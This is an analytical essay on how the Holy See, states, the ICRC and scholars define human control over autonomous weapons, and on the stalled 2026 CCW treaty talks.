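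One reason for dropping the conditions may have been diplomatic. A government that owns radar-seeking munitions would object to a rule that condemns them, but it can accept "appropriate control" and argue later about what that means. Another may be technical, since the condition that "all behaviours are well known" suits a machine that follows written rules much better than one that has learned from examples.

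The Holy See remained vague after Francis's death. In New York on 22 May 2025, the Holy See (2025) said that keeping life-and-death decisions under "meaningful human control" was a moral responsibility as well as a matter of legal accountability, but it did not define the phrase. In February 2026, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026), Daniel Pacho asked states to retain "human control and judgement in the use of force". His wording implied that control and judgement are different, since an operator might be able to stop a drone without knowing whether she should.

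### "Effective, self-aware and responsible"

The most authoritative wording is in *Magnifica Humanitas*. In the second requirement of paragraph 200, Leo XIV rules out "opaque or automated processes" for lethal decisions and says such decisions must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". In his October address, he asked for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", as Silverman quotes it in English.

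"Effective" is the adjective with the longest history in these texts. Italian distinguishes *effettivo*, which like the French *effectif* means "actual", from *efficace*, which means "producing the intended result". If "effective" means "actual", a person has effective control when her decision determines what happens, so that the weapon does not fire if she refuses. In this sense, an officer who can only record an objection while the attack goes ahead does not have effective control. Leo does not say whether control is effective when the officer may refuse but expects a reprimand for doing so.

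"Self-aware" is an odd word for a kind of control, and it may be a translation of the Italian *consapevole*, which can mean either "aware" or "well informed". A *scelta consapevole*, for example, is an informed choice. In Payne's Portuguese report on the November paper, the control has to be "conscious". "Self-aware" in May and "informed" in October may therefore be two translations of the same idea.

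In English, being informed and being self-aware are still different demands. An informed operator knows the facts, such as what the camera shows, who else is nearby and how often the software makes mistakes. A self-aware operator knows that she is deciding whether a man will die and that she may be inclined to trust the machine. An operator could study the error rates and still approve strikes out of routine, without thinking about what she is doing. She could also feel the full weight of killing while seeing only a score of 0.91, and so lack the facts she needs.

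"Responsible" has at least two senses. It may describe a person who will have to answer for the decision later, which connects the word to the chain of responsibility in paragraph 199, or a person who decides with care. Italian *responsabile* has both senses and can also mean simply "the person in charge", which an army could satisfy by putting someone's name on a duty roster.

The change from "control" to "oversight" is not necessarily a retreat, because the Italian *controllo* covers both. The *controllo passaporti* at an airport, for example, is a passport check. In English, "oversight" sounds weaker, since someone who oversees a process may only watch it and report on it. English-speaking delegates negotiate over the English words, and a government that wanted the weaker duty could quote the October address.

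The American bishops' (USCCB) guide summarises paragraph 200 as saying that lethal force cannot be handed to "automated processes" and must stay under "self-aware, responsible human control". The summary omits the words "effective" and "opaque". Without "effective", a thoughtful officer with no power to stop the weapon would meet the description. Without "opaque", the rule no longer clearly covers software that only recommends a target, for reasons nobody can examine, and leaves a person to approve it.

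Leo's second criterion, in paragraph 199, is that people must have the time that moral judgement needs. The mission had left this out in 2016. An off switch that works "at any time" is of little use to a supervisor who has two seconds to notice a mistake. Leo gives no number, and no single number would make sense, since an officer may need an hour for a building full of people and a few seconds for a missile coming at his ship. He also doesn't say when people must have this time. A captain may think for an hour before switching his gun to automatic, after which the gun fires within a second. The gun can meet the criterion if that hour counts, but no automatic defence can if each shot needs its own time for judgement.

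The third criterion, the protection of civilians, is separate from control. An officer who deliberately shells a market does wrong even if he is well informed, fully aware of what he is doing and in perfect command of his guns, because control makes the killing his own act without making it right.

### From control to agency

The November working paper changed the term again, from "control" to "agency", at least in the section heading that Catholic Culture reports. Control is a relation between a person and a machine, while agency is a person's own capacity to act. According to InfoVaticana, the diplomats also wrote that distinction and proportionality require "unique and irreplaceable human virtues". Virtues are settled qualities of character, which engineers cannot build into a weapon.

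This vocabulary predates the encyclical. The foundation's director, Alice de La Rochefoucauld, asked in its 2017 book for "a conscious and responsible human agent" wherever there is a risk of suffering or death. Lambert's closing essay called for an ethic of the responsible person aware of his or her limitations. It ended with a checklist for assessing new weapons, which includes whether their users are aware of being fascinated by machines and of what algorithms cannot do. These remarks accompanied a technical classification in 2017, but similar words had become the definition by 2026.

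The later texts still discuss the machine, since "opaque" describes a process rather than a person. Silverman reports that in October Leo also said a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. This is close to the mission's concern in 2015, but he no longer lists what people must know about a weapon's behaviour or its surroundings.

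The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose an officer is dozing beside the switch of a ship's gun on an empty sea. The switch works, the surroundings are known and the gun follows fixed rules, so the 2016 conditions are met, but his control is not self-aware. Now suppose the drone's operator has watched one street for an hour. She knows how often the software is wrong, she can refuse, and she expects to answer for what she does. Her control is effective, informed, self-aware and responsible, at least for this strike. The drone still doesn't meet the 2016 conditions, because nobody knows who is in the rest of the town or what else the software might classify as a target.

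The approaches also differ in what an outsider can check. Before a war, an inspector could test the switch, read the gun's rules and run the drone's software on ten thousand pictures of lorries, but he could not test whether an operator would be aware of what she was doing one night two years later.

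## How states, the Red Cross and scholars define the same control

The phrase Archbishop Tomasi used in May 2014, "meaningful human involvement", was close to one that campaigners had been using for a year. In an April 2013 paper on British policy, Article 36, a British group named after the treaty provision that requires states to review new weapons, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Most later definitions are either developments of this phrase or attempts to replace it.

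Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the reasoning behind "meaningful human control" in a 2016 briefing for Article 36. They started from two premises they expected most people to accept: that no machine should apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him, with no real awareness of what is happening, is not in control in any sense that matters. They used "meaningful" to stand for whatever that person lacks. Article 36 did not insist on the word and accepted that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would also leave open what kind of control is required.

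### Information, action and accountability

Article 36 had given its first answer in a memorandum for CCW delegates in November 2013, which listed three elements:

1. The operator and the planners have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting this target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
2. A person has to take a positive action to start the attack.
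3. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The operator who approved the strike on the farmer's lorry took a positive action, but she lacked the information because her screen showed how confident the software was but not why. If the drone had been set to fire unless she objected within ten seconds, the positive action would have been missing too, since staying silent is not an action.

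The list leaves open how large an "attack" is. If each missile is an attack, someone must act before each launch. If an attack can be an afternoon's operation against an armoured brigade, one order might cover forty strikes. The larger unit is plausible because Britain and several other states, when they ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, said they would judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not by its isolated parts.

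By 2016 Roff and Moyes had added the requirement that the machine be predictable, reliable and transparent. They also wanted human judgement to be timely, with a chance to intervene. On this view, even an attentive operator lacks control if nobody can predict how the weapon will behave.

### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people control an action when the process that produces it is their own and responds to reasons. A driver who would brake if a child ran out controls his car in this sense even while the road is empty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allowed the process to include a machine, and they set two conditions for human control.

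Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects.

The automatic gun in the ravine fails the tracking condition. The soldiers have reason to stop attackers and to spare a shepherd, but the gun fires at both. Suppose engineers build a gun that reliably recognises shepherds, wounded men and people with raised hands, and does not fire at them. If the officer who sets it up understands the gun and knows he will answer for it, the soldiers could have meaningful human control even while all of them are asleep. The Holy See would still reject this gun, because no human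 decides whether to shoot each particular person.

The theory has two weaknesses as a rule for armies. First, the word "relevant" is open to interpretation. A general may want the ravine closed no matter who is hurt, while the law requires him to spare the wounded, and no gun can respond to both demands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, so the general's order does not settle the matter, but someone must still decide which reasons count before anyone can test the gun. Second, tracing requires only one person, so an engineer far from the battlefield might meet the condition even if the soldier at the switch does not understand the gun.

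### Limits instead of adjectives

The ICRC mostly defines control through limits on where, when and against what an army may use a weapon. In October 2025, according to Owuamanam's summary, it called for banning autonomous weapons that carry an unacceptable risk of breaking humanitarian law, including unpredictable ones, and strictly regulating the rest. It had already described that regulation in 2021, when it called for limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. Armies would also have to keep the weapons away from civilians, and people would have to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene and switch them off in time.

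The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) drafts treaty language for two further limits, one of which would ban any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces will use these weapons, though human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups will acquire or modify them.

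The other limit would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Their status as targets does not depend on how they are being used at the time. The ICRC gives the contrasting example of a civilian bus, which is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers. A weapon launched too early or too late may hit ordinary passengers.

Much of this argument is about risk, so better sensors could weaken parts of it. The ICRC also ties "meaningful" control to the machine's performance, calling realistic testing, with adequate predictability and reliability, "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful".

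### The American formula

The United States has used different words since 2012. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the 2012 version on 25 January 2023. Under it, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", as the department put it when announcing the new text.

The directive sets no minimum for "appropriate", and "judgment" is deliberately different from "control". In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States said that nobody has to steer the weapon by hand, as long as people decide how, when, where and why to use it. It gave the example of an operator who could control every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, if he only presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommends. In this respect the American formula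 is more demanding than one that requires only control.

Other parts of the directive are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. The department must also test the weapons under realistic conditions.

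The formula may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

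CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the update to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would help close the gap in definitions that cover only the drone or missile. Under CSIS's approach, an officer who approves names from a ranked list would be using a weapon system as soon as he opened the list.

### Why some governments avoid "meaningful"

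Governments have objected to the word "meaningful" on several grounds. Humanitarian law does not define it, and Russia argued at earlier sessions that such terms have little to do with law and only politicise the talks. The word also suggests a new standard, which a commander could fail while following every existing rule. Some states take it to require that someone watch or steer the weapon throughout. Russia accepts "human control" but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods, its delegate said in September (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, machine transcript of the preparatory meeting).

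The labels do not always show what a government requires. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that Britain uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight" in its military policy, while in its wider doctrine it promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO prefers "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

The Geneva group's compromise was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". Judgement here means a person's assessment of an attack, for example whether it is lawful, and control means power over what the weapon does. "Context-appropriate" means that the amount and kind of both depend on the weapon, its target and its surroundings, so a gun defending a ship on the open sea needs less than a drone over a town. Governments can accept this wording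 and still disagree about how much the drone needs.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an earlier version of the compromise, the rolling text of 8 November 2024, prohibited weapons that operate without such judgement and control. A year later the group had dropped that prohibition but kept the phrase.

### The December 2025 text, measure by measure

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes context-appropriate human judgement and control as "needed" for compliance with international law, then lists measures by which states "should" provide it. Some of these measures are backed by a firmer rule, because the text also bans weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires.

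The first measure on the list is a responsible chain of command. A human must assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets, and give "due regard" to ethics. The measure does not require this person to assess each target.

Those responsible should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, among other things by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A commander could send a munition against one model of radar, for two hours, in a square ten kilometres wide, with at most two strikes. Compliance with these limits would be easy to check afterwards, but the commander still would not know from them whether a radar had moved beside a clinic.

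Another measure forbids the weapon from changing its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. For example, a weapon ordered to attack radars may not learn to attack generators. This rule closely matches the Holy See mission's concern in 2015 about weapons that depart from their orders. It does not cover the drone whose recognition software mistakes irrigation pipes on a lorry for rocket tubes, because that drone follows its orders but misidentifies the target.

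A state should ensure that someone can switch the weapon off in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because either is enough, a Harpy that blew itself up when it ran out of fuel could comply, although it fails the Holy See's 2016 conditions.

The last measure confines the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The ICRC reads this phrase as limiting targets to objectives that are military by nature, and it protested in August 2026 that the group had since removed that limit.

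Under further provisions covering the weapon's whole life, states should review its legality, test it in realistic simulations, train its operators and ensure they understand its capabilities and limits. States should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation against other evidence. In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked for these provisions to become the basis for legal rules. They do not apply to software that only recommends targets, which falls outside the text's definition of an autonomous weapon, even though an officer working through a list of recommendations is the person most exposed to automation bias.

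### "Control and human judgment"

UNODA lists a revised draft, which the chair circulated on 3 September 2026, and a final report, which the group adopted the next day. Over those days the word order of the requirement changed to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer clearly described the control. On its own, "control" could mean a software limit that no person monitors. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

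A smaller change in wording may matter more. The December text asked states to ensure that people *understand* what a weapon can do. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, the chair explains that understanding is difficult to ensure and that his draft instead ensures that it "can be understood". He described the adopted report in the same terms a week later. An army could therefore comply by supplying a clear manual with each weapon, even if no operator had read it.

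The July draft had also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, none of which the December text mentions by name. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version omits all four. The final version also omits earlier references to ethics and to design and development.

The report's definition also affects control, because nothing on the list applies to a weapon outside the definition. The definition excludes some attacks on a "specific group of targets". In a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair says this means a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. Six tanks that an officer has found in a valley would qualify, but "any tank in the valley" would not, because the weapon would select which ones to hit.

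Ireland had called this exclusion a loophole, because an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates. If the six tanks drive into a village while the munition is in the air, the officer's knowledge is out of date. Bangladesh wanted "a group of specific targets" instead, so that a person would have to determine each one. Both statements are in a United Nations transcript of the debate on the definition.

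Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control at every phase. The wording has not become binding since. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled.

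### The definitions compared

| Definition | Who must control | What | When | With what knowledge | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Operator and planners | Each attack | When the attack starts | Target area, reasons for the target, weapon's effects | Accountability for the outcome; no set procedure |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) | At least one person in design or use | The system's response to human reasons | No fixed moment | The system's capacities and one's own responsibility | No set procedure |
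| Red Cross (2021–2026) | Users of the weapon | Its effects, with no targeting of people | Before and during use | Enough to anticipate and limit effects | Realistic tests |
| US directive (2023) | Commanders and operators | The use of force | Whenever "appropriate" | Training and a clear interface | Tests and senior approval |
| Rolling text (December 2025) | A responsible chain of command | Effects, target types, time, area, number of engagements | Throughout the weapon's life | People understand its capacities and limits | National reviews, tests and investigations |
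| GGE report (September 2026) | Humans | Use of the weapon within the law | No constant control, on Türkiye's reading | Its use and effects can be understood | National legal reviews |
| Holy See mission (2016) | A supervisor | The autonomous mode | At any time | The surroundings and every behaviour | No set procedure |
| Leo XIV (2026) | An informed, responsible person | The lethal decision itself | With time for moral judgement | The facts, and awareness of what one is doing | A verifiable chain of responsibility and decisions that people can reconstruct |

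States and the Holy See want control for different reasons. In the Geneva texts, control is a means of complying with the law. If a weapon could reliably operate within the law with very little human involvement, a government could argue that very little control was appropriate to the context. Leo XIV wants the decision to kill to be a person's own, so a better machine does not reduce the control he requires.

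His definition is stricter than the September report in several ways. It rules out "opaque" processes as well as automated ones. It requires that a person *is* informed, while the report requires only that people *can* understand the weapon. It extends responsibility to those who design and train the system, while states cut the design and training stages from their text. It also requires that people be able to reconstruct the system's decisions, and states deleted words on traceability and explainability that would have supported this. The July draft was therefore much closer to the encyclical than the version that states adopted. The Holy See is as strict as the ICRC on weapons that target people, and it is not alone in this.

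The Holy See is much vaguer about the weapon. In the 2026 passages that define control, Leo sets no limit on duration, area or number of strikes and does not mention a switch. A naval officer could turn the December list into orders for a patrol. She would learn from "effective, self-aware and responsible" what sort of person should be in charge, but not how long the weapon may search. The mission's 2016 conditions included more detail about the weapon.

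Some of what sounds peculiar to the Holy See also appears elsewhere. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require a person to be aware of being responsible, and Roff and Moyes ask for timely judgement. Leo's call in October for independent oversight of AI is more unusual, since under the Geneva text each state carries out the checks on itself. Only the Holy See makes conscience, in the person who decides on the killing, part of control. The December text came nearest with its "due regard for ethical considerations", but that phrase was dropped in September.

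Orwell's encounter with the soldier on the parapet shows how much this adds. Orwell understood his rifle, had a lawful target in plain sight and had his finger on the trigger, so he would have met all the other definitions even if he had fired without thinking.

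## The treaty the Holy See asks for and how states have answered

In its working paper for the November 2026 review conference, the Holy See asked governments to immediately stop developing and using autonomous weapons, to conclude a binding treaty, and to set up an international organisation for artificial intelligence.

### A pause and a treaty with two tiers

Archbishop Gallagher wanted the moratorium to last until "the conclusion of negotiations", The Star reported in 2023, and in February 2026 Daniel Pacho said states should establish it "immediately", according to Crux. It would cover use and also development, which is harder to define. Engineers who teach a drone to recognise tanks so that it can alert an operator have also built much of what a drone with no operator would need. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, was more exact in 2013, when he asked each state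 to suspend testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use.

The end date is also awkward, because negotiations under a consensus rule can go on indefinitely, and a pause that lasts as long as they do might become a ban nobody had agreed to. A voluntary pause is also easy to abandon. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a test ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, but the talks survived, and the three governments signed a partial ban in 1963.

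According to InfoVaticana, the proposed treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Red Cross has proposed the same structure since 2021, but the Holy See would prohibit more weapons. Besides those that target people, it would ban those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", in wording quoted by Catholic Culture.

### How far "accidental" reaches

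Those words extend the ban well beyond anti-personnel weapons. The Harpy is a weapon for destroying radars, but mobile radars have crews and often stand near roads and houses. An army that repeatedly launches Harpies over inhabited areas can expect to kill someone it did not aim at.

Missile defences might also fall under the ban. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both airmen. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy fighter. The crew that hit the Tornado had relied on the computer's identification, and a Patriot in automatic mode would probably have shot it down too. After these two accidents, an army would struggle to claim that another was unexpected.

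The scope of the Holy See's proposed ban depends on what it means by "accidental" and "expected". "Accidental" could mean unintended, which would include bystanders whose deaths the commander foresaw, or it could cover only people hit by mistake. "Expected" could refer to a single strike or to years of use, over which even a very reliable weapon will probably kill someone by mistake. InfoVaticana paraphrases the ban more broadly, as covering systems that *can* cause accidental casualties, which would include nearly every weapon with a warhead.

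Existing law is much more permissive, because the proportionality rule allows some attacks that the commander knows will kill bystanders. On the broader readings, the Holy See would ban such attacks by autonomous weapons but still allow them by human gunners, even where the gunners would kill more people. Few autonomous weapons would then be left to regulate, perhaps a ship's gun on an empty sea or an underwater machine that destroys mines.

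The diplomats more plausibly want to prohibit weapons whose normal use will probably kill people by mistake, which would be close to the Red Cross's ban on unpredictable ones. But on any reading, whether a weapon is prohibited would depend on where an army uses it. The same munition could be lawful over a desert and unlawful over a suburb, so nobody could classify it by inspecting it at the factory.

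### An atomic energy agency for AI?

Monsignor Putzer proposed the AI organisation in December 2021. Zengarini quotes him as wanting all states to share in "the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses". The phrase is nearly identical to one in Article IV of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises access to civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons.

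The echo suggests a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology and inspects them to check that they are not diverting material to weapons. In the passage Zengarini reports, Putzer mentioned only the help. InfoVaticana's account of the 2026 paper describes an organisation that would supervise the development of autonomous weapons. That would require inspection, which would meet far more resistance. The United Nations has since set up part of the version without inspection. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it, but limited both to non-military uses.

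InfoVaticana reports that the diplomats took the appeal to halt the technological arms race from *Magnifica Humanitas*. A government that stops alone risks falling behind, and it will not believe that its rivals have stopped unless somebody can check. An organisation with inspectors would therefore do more to end a race than a moratorium that relies on trust.

### The precedent of blinding lasers

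Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) reports that Archbishop Jurkovič asked the CCW parties that year for "a courageous and enlightened decision" to prohibit autonomous weapons, and compared it to an earlier decision under the convention. The usual precedent is the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in Vienna in October 1995. Such lasers were then close to being used in battle, as a Chinese company had offered one for sale earlier that year and the US Army was developing others. The ICRC cites the protocol as evidence that states can stop a weapon before its use becomes widespread.

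However, the protocol prohibits only laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and it forbids states to transfer them. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, and Article 3 exempts any blindness those lasers cause incidentally. The protocol therefore does not cover the accidents that the Holy See wants to include.

Armies also gave up little under the protocol, since they had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier and feared that their own troops would be blinded. Governments expect much more from autonomous weapons, and some already use weapons with considerable autonomy. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is a closer precedent in that respect, because the states that joined it gave up a weapon they already had.

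### The Martens Clause

The Holy See's legal argument relies on a clause that negotiators wrote for situations they had failed to cover. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, delegates could not agree whether civilians who took up arms against an occupying army were lawful fighters or criminals. Fyodor Martens, a lawyer in the Russian delegation, got them past this by proposing that people whom no treaty covers should still have some protection. The modern version of the clause, which the CCW repeats in its preamble, says that such people remain under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The Holy See took no part in the conference because Italy had insisted that the organisers not invite Leo XIII.

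The Holy See reads the Martens Clause to mean that armies are still bound by the principles of humanity and public conscience where treaties have no specific rule. In its view, those principles count against a machine that selects its own human targets, even if no treaty mentions one.

In his study of the Holy See's position, the legal scholar Diego Mauri argues that it is well placed to invoke the Martens Clause. The Holy See is a party to the CCW, it has no army, and its moral tradition has long dealt with what conscience requires. But most people are not Catholics, and Catholics disagree about these weapons, so the Holy See's statements are only one piece of evidence about what the public conscience dictates.

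Opinion polls on lethal autonomous weapons have produced mixed results. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries, published by Stop Killer Robots in early 2021, 61 per cent of respondents opposed their use. But Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, found in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) that opposition among Americans weakened when he described situations in which the weapons would protect US troops better than the alternatives.

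Many lawyers object that the Martens Clause prohibits nothing by itself. On their view, it confirms that custom and principle still apply where treaties are silent, and treaties already address these weapons because the rules of distinction and proportionality govern every weapon. Both sides can cite the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but they did not conclude that every use of nuclear weapons would be unlawful, even though few weapons trouble the public conscience more.

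A government can therefore accept the Martens Clause and deny that it bans autonomous weapons. This is a strong objection to the claim that the weapons are already illegal, but a weaker one to the Holy See's request for a treaty, because public conscience can be a good reason to make a legal rule even if it is not yet one.

### Many votes, few armies

The General Assembly cannot impose a weapons ban, but few states have voted against its resolutions on autonomous weapons. On 2 December 2024, 166 states voted for one, Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and 15 states abstained. A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, and the United States had moved from support to opposition. In October 2026 the number in favour was 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A state can vote in favour to support more talks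 without accepting the Holy See's treaty.

Fewer states have backed a treaty. In May 2026, about 130 states supported one. Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the November conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The two totals are not directly comparable, since only 128 states belong to the CCW and some supporters of a treaty are outside it. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story carried by Geo News, reports that "nearly 130 countries" agreed on a text in September. Those countries adopted an expert group's report by consensus, and they included opponents of a treaty, so this figure is not a count of treaty supporters.

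UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty, and in October 2025 the Holy See Mission in New York "strongly" supported his call. As the deadline approached, he and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, appealed in August 2026 for urgent rules. The warning "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" appeared above The Irish Times' report of their appeal, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

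Some of the states with the most to give up oppose a binding treaty. The United States favoured voluntary norms in November, according to Jurist, while Russia contended that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons. Russia also referred delegates to a 2024 paper in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) names Israel as a third opponent. India voted against the first Assembly resolution on the subject, in 2023. It has called a binding instrument premature and wants the talks to stay in the CCW.

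China has supported a ban in principle, which seems to bring it closer to the Holy See, but its 2018 working paper defined the weapons so narrowly that a ban would affect almost nothing. A weapon would have to be lethal, act without any human involvement from start to finish, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Because the definition requires all five features, a state could comply by adding an off switch. The last two features resemble the "innovative" machines that worried the Holy See's mission in its early years, but the mission never required a weapon to have all five before objecting to it.

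Ukraine is the hardest case for the moratorium. Russian jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can complete an attack by itself is more likely to hit. If Ukraine stopped using such drones and Russia did not, the moratorium would help the invader. The reported parts of the Holy See's paper contain no exception for a country in Ukraine's position.

Ukraine is also missing from the 44 states listed in a working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted to the CCW. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the paper reproduced a joint statement whose signatories said they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the rolling text. The Holy See, which is asking for a treaty, is not on the list either, so a state's absence is poor evidence that it opposes one.

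### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres urged the Seventh Review Conference by video to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording.

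In Løvold's account, a proposal for a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen on Friday afternoon, though nobody seemed to know what that was. The majority gave way repeatedly overnight. At about two on Saturday morning, 21 November, under the draft, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three both were gone.

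In the final text, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Group of Governmental Experts will do this work in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the result should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", Jurist reports. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Associated Press, in NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), called the outcome a "softened agreement" to keep talking.

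Thöni's description is hard to defend when the two mandates are compared. The group previously had to formulate the *elements* of an instrument without prejudging its nature. It may now write the instrument itself, but the instrument's nature is still undecided, and any party can still block the result.

### Has the Holy See moved anyone?

The Holy See's paper had no visible effect on this outcome. The mandate contains no moratorium, no ban on weapons that target people and no AI organisation. Russia had the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" removed. The phrase would have suited a two-tier treaty, but it need not have come from the Holy See, since Guterres and the Red Cross had been using such language for years. The paper also came late, as it is dated the Thursday on which the draft filled with brackets. Neither Løvold nor Jurist mentions the Holy See in describing the negotiations.

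The Holy See's earlier influence is no easier to find. Jurist names seven states as leading the push for a protocol. Six of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama) have large Catholic populations, and the seventh is New Zealand. But the longer list of 44 doesn't follow this pattern. It includes Sweden, Norway, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, but not Poland, the Philippines or Argentina, Francis's country. Several of the leading states also have long records in disarmament that would explain their position without the Holy See's influence. Ireland, for example, proposed the UN resolutions that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

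There is no good evidence that the Holy See has changed any state's position on autonomous weapons. It may have encouraged states that already agreed with it, or helped ministers in Catholic countries justify their position at home. But no government has said anything comparable to what Barack Obama and Raúl Castro said in December 2014, when both publicly thanked Francis for his part in the agreement to restore relations between the United States and Cuba.

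### Leaving the CCW

Løvold concludes that states that want rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. States have done this before in several ways. In 1996, after the CCW had failed to ban anti-personnel mines, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, and 122 signed it the next year. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly also convened the conference that wrote the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Holy See voted for that treaty and ratified it on the first day it could.

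A vote would let the majority write the rules the Holy See wants, including a ban on targeting people, without Russia's agreement. But the rules would probably not bind Russia, the United States, China or Israel. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Supporters answer that a treaty can change behaviour even among states that don't join. The United States never joined the mine ban, yet it almost completely stopped using anti-personnel mines after 1991. It did, however, send such mines to Ukraine in 2024.

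The mine ban has also lost members since Russia invaded Ukraine. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they would withdraw, and the Holy See Mission called recent withdrawals a matter of "grave concern". Governments that fear an invasion might leave a ban on autonomous weapons just as quickly.

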